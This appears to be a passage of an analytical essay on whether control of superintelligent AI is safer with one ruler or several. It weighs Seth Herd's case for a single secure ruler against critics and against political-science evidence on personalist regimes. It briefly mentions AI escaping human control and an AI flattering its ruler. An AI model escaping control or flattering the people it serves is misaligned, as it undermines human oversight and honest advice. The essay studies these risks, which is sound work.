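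Norway shows that such a change need not harm anyone. It would be more worrying if government revenue rose while spending on schools and health fell, or if governments began to withdraw benefits they had granted after protests. If most of a country's officials went on strike for a week and the taxes still came in, that would show the government had lost one of its main reasons to bargain with them.

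The length of a developer's lead says little about the balance between developers unless we also know how fast AI is progressing. If developers regularly overtook one another, or if open models kept pace, that would suggest the balance was holding. If one developer stayed ahead for several generations of models, and its competitors took longer to match each new one, the balance would be failing even if every company was still growing.

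## Is rule by several better than rule by one?

Keeping the leading developers evenly matched is worth the trouble only if people would be better off under several rulers than under one. Most writers on AI assume they would be. But Seth Herd, who writes about how to keep advanced AI under human control, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the fewer people who control superintelligence at the start, the safer everyone else will be.

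### The argument for one secure ruler

Herd thinks past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Many monarchs risked death if they lost power, and sometimes their families risked torture. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Officials also misled their rulers. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

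Nobody could overthrow a ruler who had an obedient superintelligence and no rivals. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and his AI adviser would know the truth and tell him if he asked. Herd believes that most people, including most powerful people, have more goodwill than ill will towards others and behave better when they feel safe. In Herd's view, competition for power corrupts people, but secure power "probably purifies". Over decades or centuries, a moderately decent ruler would hear his critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and gradually become a better person.

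If several people each had their own superintelligence, they would have reason to fear one another again. Any of them could use theirs to invent new weapons or build a stronger AI, and whoever struck first might win everything. Herd compares this kind of AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. Giving it to millions of people would be worse, because some would be vicious and the rest would need a defence against every weapon anyone invented. Preventing attacks would require watching everybody, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that distributing the AI was meant to avoid. Having more owners also makes it more likely that somebody will build an AI that escapes human control. Herd says he would be undecided without that last danger.

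Herd gives a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as he wants. Judging by the people most likely to gain control, he puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%. He acknowledges that these are guesses. They leave almost no room for a lasting mediocre future, which he considers unlikely because a ruler would probably tire of it. He would rather slow down, or not build such AI at all until people understand it better.

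Herd's argument is much weaker against an oligarchy that shares one AI. He accepts that a small cooperative group controlling a single superintelligence would have most of the same advantages and probably be safer. Suppose each possible ruler has a 5% chance of being a monster, so the risk with one ruler is 5%. If five people each own a superintelligence that could ruin the world, the risk that at least one of them is a monster is about 23%. If the five share an AI that acts only on a majority vote, at least three would have to be monsters, and the risk is about 0.1%.

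The last figure is too optimistic, because a ruthless contest for power could select five similar people, and one monster might get rid of the other four. But the example shows that the danger Herd describes comes from people who can act alone. His objection would apply to a truce that gave each partner a separate superintelligence, but mostly not to one that gave them joint authority over a single system.

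### Whether a ruler without rivals would improve

Leopold's career also supplies an argument against Herd. Herd's opponent in a written debate points out that Leopold was good to the Belgians while treating the Congolese horribly. In Belgium he had to govern with a parliament, but in the Congo he answered to nobody. Since he was the same man in both places, his character can't explain the difference.

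Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence could get without hurting anyone. His opponent's harder case is the early United States, which did not need Native Americans' labour and wiped many of them out. Herd blames this on greed for land. Neither case shows how somebody with absolute power and nothing material to gain would behave. Such a ruler might still want things that machines can't make, such as sincere admiration or a world that practises his religion. Herd lists forced adulation and a halt to moral progress among the risks.

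A reader of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* complains that it amounts to saying "real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader thinks a good person doesn't hurt others even when doing so is profitable, so rulers who did terrible things for profit were bad people. Herd answers that profit would no longer matter, and that the average outcome would be good as long as the ruler had more empathy than cruelty.

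Another critic doubts that comfort improves people. Many of us reconsider how we live only when something has gone wrong, and a ruler with obedient AI could prevent that from ever happening. The critic argues that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for, and faced only the difficulties he requested, would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. An adult ruler would likewise be challenged only if he asked his AI for it, and he could always find something more enjoyable to do. The AI might also lead him towards whatever creed its training happened to favour.

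Herd responds that the ruler doesn't have to improve. If he cares even slightly more about people's happiness than about their suffering, he can tell the AI to make their lives better. This claim is more modest and easier to believe. But the ruler would still decide what counted as a better life, and nobody could make him reconsider.

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives a different explanation of why people behave well. Society rewards kindness and punishes cruelty, and since people find it hard to hide their motives completely, becoming decent is often easier than pretending. Someone with enough power no longer depends on others' approval, and the people around him stop telling him unwelcome truths, so his worse desires can grow. Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would no longer need to do wrong to gain more. He thinks several AI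 projects could keep each other decent by competing for customers and punishing abuses, provided they didn't collude. The essay is deliberately one-sided because he expects powerful people to notice the benefits of centralisation on their own.

He also objects to living at somebody else's mercy, even if that person is kind, just as slavery is wrong even under a kind master. This counts against dictatorship however the dictator rules, and it counts against oligarchy too, because people outside the group would be at the mercy of five rulers instead of one.

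Herd and Cotton-Barratt both think circumstances shape character, but they disagree about whether rulers behave badly because they are afraid or because nobody can hold them to account. These two causes are hard to tell apart in historical cases, because rulers who escaped their colleagues' control usually still had reason to fear them.

### War, repression and growth under past rulers

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of authoritarian regime started military disputes with other states. She sorted the regimes by whether the leader's colleagues could hold him to account and whether soldiers or civilians were in charge. Civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks argues that colleagues can punish a leader for a foolish war, though military officers are more willing than civilians to approve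 of force. In regimes dominated by one man, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a reckless leader, and the men who reach the top tend to be inclined to use force.

However, the conditions that lead to military rule may also lead to war. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim, 2016) argues that countries with disputed borders build large armies, which then seize power at home and fight the neighbours. Once Kim accounted for territorial rivalries, military regimes were no more likely than civilian ones to start disputes. When Kim also accounted for the tendency of some pairs of countries to quarrel whoever governs them, civilian dictatorships looked more aggressive than military ones.

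Kim's results weaken Weeks's claim about soldiers but support her claim about restraint, because civilian regimes dominated by one man were the most belligerent. But monarchies were the most peaceful, which suggests that having a single person at the top need not make a state aggressive. This doesn't show that an unchecked ruler would be peaceful, because kings often share power with relatives. Kim reports that Lai and Slater (2006) doubt that limits on the leader matter much and instead think insecure military rulers start conflicts to rally support at home.

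Personal rule also seems to be worse for people inside the country. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured how much power each leader held personally on a graded scale. They found that repression increased as leaders gathered more personal power. Some of the relationship could run the other way, since leaders can gain personal power by arresting colleagues.

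Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, argue that a dictator who brings rivals into his government can see how much support they have, so he has less need to restrict everybody's freedoms. But government posts can also strengthen the rivals, as in Paine's model, and that gives him more reason to imprison, torture or kill them. Sharing power this way may therefore be better for the public than for the rivals who join the government.

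Economic growth is harder to compare, because a leader who loses power during a recession may not have caused it. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by comparing growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, at times unrelated to the economy. The change of leader made a clear difference to growth in autocracies, especially where the leader had faced few constraints, but not in democracies. The difference could be for better or worse, so personal rule seems to make growth depend more on who rules, rather than reliably making it poor.

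Joseph Wright's *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008) found that legislatures were associated with faster growth in single-party and military regimes, and with slower growth in personal regimes and monarchies. Wright judged that legislatures could bind the ruler in the first two types of regime but not in the other two. This favours shared rule, but he inferred a legislature's power from the type of regime. Rulers who depend on private investors may also be more willing to create a real legislature, so the legislature may not explain all of the faster growth.

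### What the evidence can say about a ruler with no rivals

None of these rulers was secure in Herd's sense. They all grew old, and most had armed neighbours and subordinates who might betray them. How far the findings apply to a ruler with superintelligence depends on which causes of bad government would still exist.

The findings on war would matter mainly before a dictator won, since afterwards he would have no rival states to start a war with. Debs and Goemans (2010), whose work Kim discusses, argue that rulers who expect prison or death after losing office are less willing to make peaceful bargains. A dictator who could never lose office would not have that fear, and he would have less reason to torture colleagues who couldn't threaten him.

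Ignorance is a more doubtful case. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who has killed or jailed his opponents can expect the same treatment if he falls, so he chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence. They then fail to stop disasters such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. AI could break this cycle by being loyal and competent. But a ruler might order it to flatter him or stop questioning his plans. Herd thinks someone strong enough to seize power is unlikely to do this, though he admits that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers.

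Two of Weeks's explanations would apply fully. A struggle for sole control of superintelligence could favour violent and ambitious people, and nobody could remove the winner afterwards. Herd expects time and good advice to correct a bad ruler, whereas countries in the past could also wait for him to die.

That difference makes rule by one person much riskier. Suppose half of all rulers are good and half are bad, and each normally lasts 20 years. Over a century, a country has about a 3% chance of getting five bad rulers in a row. If the first ruler can stay forever, the chance of a century of bad rule is 50%. The chance of a century of good rule is also much higher, but someone who most wanted to avoid permanent misery would still reject a permanent ruler. Shared rule could also become permanent, but partners who could still outvote or replace one another could correct at least some mistakes.

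### Rulers who agree at other people's expense

Even if several rulers corrected one another's mistakes, they might not care about anyone else. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues hope that widening control from a committee to Congress would bring in people who do. If one in ten powerful people would make a real sacrifice for outsiders, a single ruler has a 10% chance of being one of them. A committee of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and Congress, with 535 members, would probably include more than 50.

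If only one of ten rulers cared about outsiders, he would still lose every vote, so he could protect them only if he had a veto or something to trade. *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the powerful, and that a variety of values makes "moral trade" possible. For example, a member who cared about the poor could support a colleague's plan to settle Mars in return for the colleague's vote to guarantee everyone an income. The trade works because each gives up something that matters less to him than what he gets. It fails if his colleagues want outsiders' land or obedience more than anything he can offer.

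Rulers who keep their promises to each other can also agree to exploit everyone else, because they share the gains and the people who lose have no vote. Colombia's two main parties kept to their power-sharing agreement for 16 years while excluding other political groups. Replacing one ruler with several can also reduce some abuses and leave others in place, as happened in the Congo. In 1908, after years of protest abroad, the Belgian state took the colony from King Leopold. The worst abuses of his regime declined, but forced labour continued, and no Congolese could vote until 1957, and then only in a few cities.

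Campaigners could press Belgium to act because foreign newspapers and governments were beyond Leopold's control. People under a worldwide oligarchy would have nobody outside it to appeal to, so they would need one of the rulers to take their side.
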